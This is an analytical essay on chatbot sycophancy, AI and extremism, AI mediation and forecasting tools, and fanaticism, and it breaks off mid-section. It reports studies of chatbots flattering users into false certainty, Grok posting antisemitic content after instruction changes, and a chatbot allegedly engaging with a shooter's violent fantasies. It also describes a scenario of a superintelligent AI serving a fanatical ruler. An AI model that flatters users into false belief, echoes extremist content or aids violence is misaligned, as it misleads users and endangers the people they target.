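Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his government is hiding crimes by migrants. He asks a chatbot, which he assumes agrees with 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. Each time it agrees with him, his odds should rise fourfold, so he is 80% sure after the first agreement, 94% after the second and over 98% after the third. But if the chatbot really agrees with 80% of both true and false ideas, its agreement isn't evidence, and he should still be 50% sure.

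He might also come back each time with a bolder version of the idea, and the chatbot might validate that too. Chandra and colleagues (2026) modelled such a loop mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. According to an account by the United Nations University, even a perfectly rational user could fall into the loop in their model. Such a model shows that a spiral is possible, but not how many people enter one.

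A chatbot can make its users more confident in a mistaken belief without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) adapts a classic puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind some numbers. In the original, people see 2, 4, 6 and tend to guess "even numbers that go up by two", when the rule is only that the numbers go up. If a helper then offers 8, 10, 12, they become more confident and learn nothing, whereas 3, 7, 50 would show them that their guess was too narrow. In the study, an ordinary GPT chatbot behaved just like one that the researchers had told to supply confirming examples. Its users got no closer to the truth, but their confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first round and the third, a small effect (about 0.24 standard deviations) over one short session.

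### Flattery about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 Americans, on how chatbot flattery affects political opinions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, which divided 1,083 participants into four groups. One group discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, another with a version told to validate participants' views, and a third with a version told to question them. The fourth group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

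*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. "Extreme" here means further from the middle of a scale, so moving from 70 to 73 on gun control does not mean that someone has become more accepting of violence.

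In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation by having some chatbots give facts and others only validate or disagree. When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to the flattering one ended up more extreme than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but without facts there was no difference. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which factual claims accounted for most of the effect. A chatbot could therefore stop complimenting users and still make their opinions more extreme by choosing facts that suit them.

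Users would have trouble noticing, because they regarded the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After being flattered, they also rated themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

### Flattery in a quarrel

People also ask chatbots about their disputes with friends and relatives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models 11,587 questions and statements about personal situations. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did on average. In 2,000 of the cases, chosen because users of the website Reddit had voted that the person asking was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. Strangers on a forum devoted to judging people are probably harsher than friends would be, but approving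 of half the people they condemned is still very lenient.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The flattering model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Compared with users of the other model, its users rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. Effects were larger when people only imagined themselves in a conflict. Telling people that the advice came from a person or from an AI made no clear difference. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also found that the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point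 of view less often.

This has something in common with hatred between groups, which also involves certainty of being right and a lack of interest in the other side's view. But everyone in the experiments got AI advice, so the gap between the two models could come partly from the less flattering one making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. It compared a flattering AI model with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Flattery made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. If that leads people to withdraw from friends who would challenge them, flattery could indirectly harden their views, but nobody has followed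 users for long enough to find out.

### What happens with ordinary advice?

The experiments with flattering chatbots mostly compare one chatbot with another. To find out whether a normal assistant makes people more extreme, researchers have to compare it with no assistant at all. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, including how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and whether to support an inflationary policy. Each participant went through ten of them:

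1. The participant reads about the decision and says which way they are leaning.
2. Chance assigns them to no chat, a chat with a normal assistant, or a chat with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.
3. Anyone assigned to a chat talks with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for between two and a half and four minutes.
4. The participant makes a final decision, often with real money at stake.

If flattery pushes people further the way they were already leaning, two groups with opposite leanings should end up further apart. The researchers therefore calculated

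$$\text{effect} = (U - D)_{\text{chat}} - (U - D)_{\text{no chat}}$$

where *U* is the average final choice of people who first leaned towards a higher answer and *D* is the average for those who leaned lower. Suppose that without a chat, people inclined to be generous give a stranger $1.80 and the others give 60 cents, a gap of $1.20. If they give $1.70 and 70 cents after a chat, the gap is $1.00 and the effect is −20 cents.

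The normal assistant flattered participants, giving 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet the gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. It narrowed at least somewhat clearly in 10 of the 30 decisions and widened in only one. Even the extra-flattering assistant did not push people further apart than no chat did, though it brought them together less than the normal one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers beforehand what they expected, and 82% predicted that AI advice would widen the gap.

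The likely explanation is that a slanted adviser can still be informative. After talking to the normal assistant, people more accurately answered questions that have a correct answer. The gap also narrowed more when the assistant stated more facts and opposing arguments. Users may also have learned to discount some of the praise. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, which is consistent with experience helping. The man who asks about migrants would be much safer if he knew that his chatbot agrees with almost everyone.

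These results are the best evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbots push their users to extremes. But most participants had formed their leaning only a minute earlier, about a game or an investment that involved no enemies or loyalties. Each decision also involved only one short conversation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots affect somebody who has hated a group for years and talks to a chatbot about it every night.

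The *Financial Times*' data editor has similarly argued that chatbots tend to lead people towards mainstream opinion and expert judgement, according to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). An engagement-ranked feed can satisfy someone with an unusual belief by showing them others who share it, whereas a chatbot has to produce its own answer, drawing on a vast range of writing.

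### Do companies gain from flattery?

In both sets of flattery experiments, people preferred the version that agreed with them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that measures success by ratings and return visits therefore has little reason to remove flattery, even if it harms users' judgement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic concluded in 2024 that AI assistants in general are sycophantic, probably in part because human raters favour sycophantic answers.

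But people do not want unlimited flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the extra-flattering assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the normal one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the normal assistant, with no upward trend over time. Companies may already be close to the level of flattery that users like best. If so, competition should not make assistants much more sycophantic, but it will not make them challenge users more either.

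Developers can reduce sycophancy directly by subtracting points during training when an answer endorses a mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties worked, and they calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. However, somebody has to decide which beliefs are false. This is easy for a question like the capital of Australia but harder for a topic like gun control, where a chatbot can also agree with users implicitly by selecting facts that support their view.

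### When the slant comes from the maker

A chatbot can also spread extremist ideas that its user never raised. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, which directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions and monitor Grok around the clock.

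In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that a faulty update had been live for 16 hours. According to xAI, the update included instructions not to be afraid of offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts by X users. If so, the episode was partly a case of sycophancy, though one in which everybody on X could read the chatbot's replies.

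Both explanations come from the company itself. They show that a few lines of instructions can change what a chatbot tells a very large audience, without retraining. Outsiders noticed quickly because the posts were public and grotesque. A milder slant in private conversations would be harder to spot, though the covert persuasion experiment suggests it would have less effect than people might fear.

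### Chatbots in criminal cases

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, climbed the walls of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. Melley (2023) reports in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* that a chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged him, and he received a nine-year sentence.

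It is hard to say how much difference the chatbot made. According to The New Daily (2023), Chail had thought about the killing since adolescence, so the chatbot probably did not give him the idea. But he had told nobody else about it, and a human confidant might have tried to stop him or called the police. His mental state complicates the matter further, and the judge had to weigh conflicting psychiatric evidence (*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023).

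A more recent case is the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. The attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, according to a court filing covered in the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (2026). The filing describes ChatGPT engaging with fantasies of mass violence, and CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses it of giving practical help. OpenAI had blocked the account eight months before the attack but did not alert the police, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI* (2026).

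These are allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them. Dozens of messages a day about killing could feed an obsession or result from one. The filing, as reported, describes a fascination with massacres more than a political ideology, so the case may be better evidence about chatbots and violence than about chatbots and extremism.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies counter terrorist use of their services, counts more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, with over 70 deaths. Such totals will grow even if chatbots influence no one. If a quarter of the population uses chatbots, about a quarter of attackers will probably use them too, just as they use search engines and maps. To show that chatbots increase violence, researchers would need to find that attackers use them more than similar people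 who do not attack, or that attacks increase where chatbots spread first. As with YouTube's recommendations, such studies could miss an effect on very few people, even if it led to deaths.

### How extremist groups use generative AI

Extremist organisations mostly seem to treat AI as a tool for people who already share their aims. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, reports that both jihadist and far-right networks use AI widely to produce and spread propaganda. Jihadist groups have given their regional branches training and guidelines on using it. In interviews for a Cambridge University project, militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, said they use chatbots "a lot" to improve their operations.

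ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Police in Montreal, for instance, allege that a teenager they arrested in August 2026 may have used it to plan an attack on a school. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. These cases are evidence that AI can help people who have decided to attack, but much weaker evidence that it recruits people. Researchers usually learn about a plotter's chatbot use only after the plotter has decided to attack, and AI-written propaganda may persuade no better than the propaganda it replaced.

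Refusals provide some protection. When Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with terrorism-related requests, about two thirds of the models did not give answers that it judged helpful to terrorists. But extremists share tips on getting round refusals, and a group needs only one model that will answer. Refusals by the others help mainly with people who don't try several models, such as a lonely teenager who confides in whichever assistant is already on his phone.

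## Can AI help groups and governments decide better?

Even if a chatbot corrects people's false beliefs, a committee of well-informed people may still fail to agree, or turn down a deal that all of them would prefer to no deal. Forethought has sketched many AI tools for such problems. *AI tools for collective epistemics* covers how groups can know what to believe, *Design sketches* (2026) covers forecasting and political analysis, and *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers agreements. The table lists the main tools.

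| Tool | What it would do | How near it was in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mediation | Gather private views and propose statements that most members can accept | Tested in experiments; some commercial services |
| Notes on misleading content | Add context that readers on both sides find helpful | In use on X; a version for the whole web is a sketch |
| Reliability tracking | Show how well someone's past claims have held up | Sketch |
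| Forecasting | Give a probability in answer to an ordinary question | Close to the best humans on short-term questions |
| Scenario planning | Run hundreds of simulated futures and compare them | Basic version feasible, but hard to check |
| Negotiation | Let AI delegates look for a deal on their owners' behalf | Feasible for low stakes; not secure enough for high ones |
| Arbitration | Settle disputes cheaply and neutrally | Basic steps feasible; nobody can yet prove neutrality |
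| Confidential verification | Check that a party is keeping a deal without revealing its secrets | Mostly a sketch |

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested mediator comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works with small groups, typically of five, whose members never talk to each other directly:

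1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible "group statements" from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the drafts that do best.
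5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each privately criticises the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The members rank those too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Suppose three members want to lower the voting age and two do not, and the model has drafted one statement for each side and a compromise. A common way to count ranked votes is to compare the drafts in pairs. If all three supporters rank their own side's statement above the compromise, their statement wins three to two. If just one of them prefers the compromise, the compromise beats both one-sided statements three to two. The predicted vote therefore helps a minority only when somebody in the majority prefers a compromise. Designers can choose a different rule, and an earlier version of the system included one that considered only the most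 dissatisfied member.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

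The critiques helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one about two thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment the machine wrote some of the later statements without seeing the critiques, and people ranked those lower.

The researchers also measured how united each group was by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, as if one group in five had moved from three–two to four–one and the rest had stayed the same. In the first set of groups, the share with unanimous views rose from 23% to 39%. When another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, their groups became no less divided.

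Mediation seems to matter, but the mediator may not have to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that the machine's main advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and human mediators needed several minutes.

In April and May 2023, the researchers tried the machine in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population. The members discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Groups again became less divided, and on some questions opinion moved in the same direction across the assembly. Support rose from 60% to 75% for having fewer people in prison and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, while views on Brexit did not change.

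Such shifts may have been caused by the model steering people. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements on one side moved further towards that side, and found no clear link. But they compared only about 126 group discussions, so they could have missed a moderate influence. They also had no second assembly that deliberated without AI for comparison.

A more basic limitation is that people can agree on something false. The machine does not check facts, and the assembly left out the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies normally hear. If five people all wrongly believe that crime is rising, the machine will help them say so in a statement they all like. The experiments also measured positions on policy, and Argyle and colleagues' work on persuasion suggests that people can move closer on policy without respecting each other more. The experiments provide little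 evidence about bitter enemies, because the researchers screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments.

### Does consensus bury the minority?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's 2025 argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, in which people speak for themselves and consensus is not the goal. A statement that everybody endorses may also avoid the subject they disagree about.

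In small groups, the machine did fairly well by this standard. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and a computer analysis of the wording estimated the weight of their opinions at 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in roughly 30% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

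Large groups are harder for AI to help. Weinberg's *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (May 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them fear its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold their comments into a heading like "community impact" or drop them. Giving each view space in proportion to its support would not protect them either. The machine's statements in the comparison with human mediators averaged 126 words, so the 200 people's 2% share would be two or three words.

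*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that seeking approval from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements, and proposes working in layers to avoid this. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for the whole group. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level and see where a concern had disappeared. However, a concern that only one person at a table raises may disappear in the first round, and nobody has yet shown that the method works with real groups of this size.

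It may be better to map a group's opinions than to ask for a single statement. Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan's government has used, lets people vote on each other's comments and then maps the clusters of opinion, which keeps disagreements visible. Organisers who want a summary can show participants how the system classified their comments and let them report mistakes. Weinberg would bar any tool from public use if it protects rare and dissenting views less well than human summarisers do.

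### What governments have tried

Governments have mostly used AI for simpler tasks than mediation. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* examined 50 cases in 22 countries and found that the most common uses were sorting comments, translating, and answering questions about how to take part. Most of the cases were pilots or one-off projects, and local governments were the most active.

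OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes several examples. In 2021 the Chilean Senate brought 514 people together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare, with an automated facilitator that shared out speaking time. In 2024 the city of Cambridge in England used AI to analyse residents' comments on building design, and its staff estimated that this halved the analysis time. In Derry/Londonderry in Northern Ireland, a peacebuilding charity used AI in April 2025 to transcribe and summarise residents' discussions about safety. According to People Powered's *Voice Matters*, people there still find it very hard to talk openly about paramilitaries, so an accurate record of what they do say is valuable, but it must be kept secure.

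Weinberg reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, work through more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. California first used its Engaged California platform to consult people on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* reports that the state has extended the platform to cover the effects of AI on jobs and communities, and that live forums for a smaller, representative group are planned for later in 2026.

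These cases show that AI can save officials time and let them read comments they might otherwise have skimmed. But nobody compared the resulting decisions with ones made without the tools, so the cases are not evidence that the decisions were better.

They also depend on the companies that supply the software. Weinberg writes that public bodies often lack the staff to judge what they are buying and routinely waive their right to inspect how it works, and that no international standard exists for such tools. A council could hide opposition to a housing scheme without censoring anyone, by choosing a supplier whose software groups the objections under a dull heading. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, think that the search for technical fixes is itself harmful.

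Many people may also avoid deliberations that use AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, and might have been more willing if they had. But if sceptics stay away, the assembly no longer represents the public, and this matters most when the topic is AI.

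Even willing people have limited time to deliberate. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI makes the mediator faster, but participants still have to read, write and come back. The paper describes a system in which AI representatives would deliberate on people's behalf. This could include far more people, but they would not hear the other side themselves, so they would have no particular reason to change their opinions.

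### Community Notes: rewarding agreement across a divide

X already runs a system that looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful or not. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide what everybody sees. Community Notes instead fits a model to the ratings:

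$$\text{predicted rating} = \text{average} + \text{user leniency} + \text{note helpfulness} + (\text{user viewpoint} \times \text{note viewpoint})$$

The last term represents support that comes from shared politics. It is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. "Note helpfulness" is the support that remains after the model accounts for shared politics, and X shows a note to everyone only if this number is high enough. The program infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to declare a party.

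In a simplified example, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the average is 0.5, and all users are equally lenient. Left-wing users have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing users +1. A hundred people rate each of two notes:

| | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Overall approval | Note viewpoint | Note helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 say helpful | 0 of 10 say helpful | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
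| Note B | 40 of 50 say helpful | 40 of 50 say helpful | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for right-wing raters, which matches their ratings. Politics explains all of the note's support, so its helpfulness score is zero. Fewer people like Note B overall, but it scores higher because both sides like it. An organised group would gain little by adding many more left-wing votes to Note A.

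*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites research that found Community Notes effective at identifying low-quality information. But its formula measures agreement between opposing sides, so a true note that one side rejects gets the same score as propaganda. The method therefore works best on cases like a mislabelled photograph, where partisans on both sides will accept the evidence, and worst on the disputes that divide them most.

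It is also slow by design, since a note needs ratings from people with different viewpoints before it can appear. Most proposed notes never appear, and by the time one does, the false post may already have reached most of its audience. In 2025 X began to let AI programs write notes, while leaving the ratings to people. This should help with posts that no volunteer has got round to, but it won't shorten the wait for ratings and could lengthen it if the same volunteers have many more notes to read. AI raters would remove the delay, but also the reason to trust a note, which is that people from both sides approved it.

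### Keeping score of who was right

Notes deal with one claim at a time. Forethought's reliability tracker would cover a speaker's record on a subject and attach a warning if that record was bad. If readers used it, speakers would have more reason not to lie. But someone has to choose which statements to count and decide whether a claim like "the economy is strong" was true. A tracker's owner could make an opponent look unreliable by counting only their worst statements, even if every entry was accurate.

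Forethought suggests starting with a narrower and therefore safer use, comparing what public agencies say about their spending and performance with the published figures. A more ambitious version would let AI compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and pass only the discrepancies to human inspectors. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. With such a tool, inspectors might have noticed much earlier that the Post Office's internal records did not support its public claims, if it had handed over honest records.

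Forecasts are the easiest statements to score, because a well-written forecast says in advance what would prove it wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{average of } (\text{forecast probability} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

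ForecastBench, a public benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In early 2026, Grok 4.2 scored 0.102 and the median of the superforecasters' forecasts scored 0.085, where lower is better. A forecaster who was wrong by the same amount every time would get those scores with errors of about 32 and 29 percentage points. The median is hard to beat because individual mistakes tend to cancel out in it. The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in January 2027, and thought its tests probably underrated the models, which had few tools.

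A government could therefore soon have forecasts as good as those of the best human teams, at a tiny fraction of the price. It would also have good reason to trust them, because an official who knows nothing about language models can look up the last thousand events to which a system gave a 70% chance and check whether about 700 happened. Developers can also use this record as feedback in training, and it is much harder to game than human ratings, which flattery can raise.

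Such a record is weaker evidence about the decisions that matter most. Benchmarks mainly use questions that resolve soon, but Forethought notes that many important questions concern new situations, for which past frequencies are a poor guide. Some forecasts used in policy advice can never be checked. Suppose a minister asks whether unemployment will pass 6% if she raises a tax, then decides not to raise it. Nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. Long-range scenarios are also hard to check, since a story about 2030 can be coherent and persuasive for years before anyone learns that it was wrong.

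No future event will settle whether the tax is fair. A system with an excellent forecasting record might give poor moral advice, and users who trust its forecasts could easily trust its moral advice too. Forethought suggests testing which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions with known answers, then relying on those kinds for other questions. That may help with strategy, but it is less promising for ethics, where people disagree about which answers are known.

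### Deals, inspectors and cartels

Rivals can share a forecast and still fail to act on it, because neither trusts the other. Suppose two countries would each gain 10 from a pause in building some dangerous technology, and each would lose 20 if it paused while the other cheated. With no deal, both get 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps its word, the expected gain from pausing is

$$10p - 20(1-p)$$

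which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. At 50% the expected result is a loss of 5, so both refuse a deal that both want. If an inspector whom they trust raised *p* to 90%, each would expect to gain 7.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) suggests that AI could act as an arms inspector that does not leak what it sees. In Forethought's later sketch, the two sides first agree on the questions. The AI reads one side's confidential records, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its answers to both sides, along with how sure it is that it had proper access. The operators then delete the data. Much of the technology does not exist. Each side would need proof that the inspector was running the agreed program and had no hidden way to send data out. A side that wanted to cheat could also try to show the inspector convincing fake records.

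AI could also help rivals find a deal in the first place. Each party would tell its own AI delegate what it really wants, and a neutral mediator would search for terms that suit everyone. People could try this first on small disputes, such as where to set an office thermostat. Mathematical results on bargaining show that even with a perfect mediator, a party will sometimes do better by misstating its position. A sycophantic delegate might also tell its owner that an unreasonable demand was reasonable, which would make agreement less likely.

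Tools that help people make good agreements also help them make bad ones. Firms that secretly fix prices have trouble trusting each other, because each can profit by quietly undercutting the rest and they can't ask a court to enforce the deal. A confidential AI inspector would solve that problem. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the dangers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible, as well as promises.

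Forethought still expects the benefits to outweigh the harms, partly because the rest of society could use the same tools to organise against plotters, though it admits this depends on the details. The argument is strong for tools that work in the open, like a public mediator, since a cartel gains little from a discussion that everyone can read. It is much weaker for confidential verification, which is unfortunately the tool that rival governments have the most to gain from.

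### When nobody has to listen

A group can find common ground, and a forecaster can be right, without affecting policy. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one person in three thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, and slightly more than one in three thought it would change a policy if most people opposed it. The OECD concludes that AI cannot close the gap between consultation and decision. AI could even widen that gap if cheap software lets governments hold many more consultations without acting on them.

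Governments do sometimes act on public consultation. In the early 2000s, Americans began to argue over the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which many people thought were unfair to some patients. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in repeated rounds of public consultation. The resulting formula was widely praised, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator that drafts a statement in seconds would have shortened the drafting, but probably not most of the bargaining and persuading.

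Advice also helps only if someone inside the organisation wants it. Forethought points out that adopting a forecasting tool has to suit a particular official, who will risk his reputation and budget on it, and that an official has good reason to find fault with the tool if it would predict that his favourite project will fail. One way round this is to agree on the method before anyone knows its results, while each side still expects to be proved right. For example, before any party knows whose bills will look expensive, a parliament could agree to publish AI forecasts of what every major bill will cost, and later to publish the errors in those forecasts.

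## Would AI change the minds of committed fanatics, or serve them?

Mediators, forecasts and inspectors help people who want a deal or an accurate answer, and a committed fanatic may want neither. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay by David Althaus and co-authors, argues that committed fanatics would use advanced AI to enforce their beliefs rather than test them. If so, some of the worst futures could come from AI that does exactly what its owner wants.

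### What makes someone a fanatic?

Fanaticism is most dangerous when its three marks occur together: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and willingness to use any means. The certainty is usually about a book, a leader or a party. The Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, described their leadership in a slogan as "an organization that cannot make mistakes". Fanatics can count even people who disagree only in part as enemies, which is why Islamic State murdered other Muslims for not being pious enough.

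People have these traits in different degrees. A Nazi who was only fairly sure of his views could still change his mind, and someone who hated a group but ruled out violence would do much less harm. People can also have strong convictions without being fanatics. Martin Luther King's aims were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies of other races and opposed violence.

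A chatbot that corrects errors is meant to reduce certainty, which may be the hardest mark of fanaticism to change because fanatics regard doubt as evil. An AI mediator would struggle too. For example, the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism. If each side considers full control of the site a sacred duty, no compromise will satisfy both.

The essay roughly estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people hold fanatical views, based mainly on surveys about whether violence for a cause is justified. Very few of them will ever attack anyone. The essay counts only three governments with clearly fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. But fanatical movements can grow quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded.

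### Did fanatics do most of the killing?

As historical evidence, Althaus and his co-authors count deaths from deliberate mass violence since 1800, including only events that killed more than 500,000 people. Of about 253 million deaths, they attribute 174 million (69%) to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones; about 15% fall in neither group. They consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest events. The exceptions are the First World War, driven mainly by rivalry between great powers, and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, driven mainly by greed.

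They add that they are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications. Some of the totals also include deaths that were not deliberate killings. Perhaps half of the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that a self-proclaimed messiah started in 1850, came from hunger and disease.

The count leaves out famines judged unintended, including 25–30 million deaths in British India and about 30 million in Mao's Great Leap Forward. Adding both would raise the total to roughly 310 million. The fanatical share would then be about 56% if Mao's famine counts as a blunder, or 66% if it counts as a result of fanaticism. Either way, it would still be a majority, but a smaller one.

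A bigger problem is that the count shows who did the killing, but not what would have happened without the ideology. Germany had grievances and an economic crisis in the early 1930s, and might have started a war under an ordinary nationalist. The Holocaust is much harder to imagine without Nazi beliefs. So we can't use the 69% to work out how many deaths a cure for fanaticism would have prevented, though the number would surely be large.

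Only deliberate deaths are counted because they reveal what people want. Technology has already greatly reduced deaths from hunger and infectious disease. If that continues, the remaining harm will depend increasingly on the aims of whoever controls the technology.

### Three ways to align an AI with a fanatic

In the essay's scenario, set in 2040, the leader of a theocratic state obtains a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorists abroad. What the AI does for him depends on what its developers aligned it with.

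In the simplest form of intent alignment, the AI serves the leader's **present wishes**. If he wants to find every secret unbeliever in the country, the AI finds them. Making the AI more reliable makes this worse, because he gets what he asked for with fewer mistakes.

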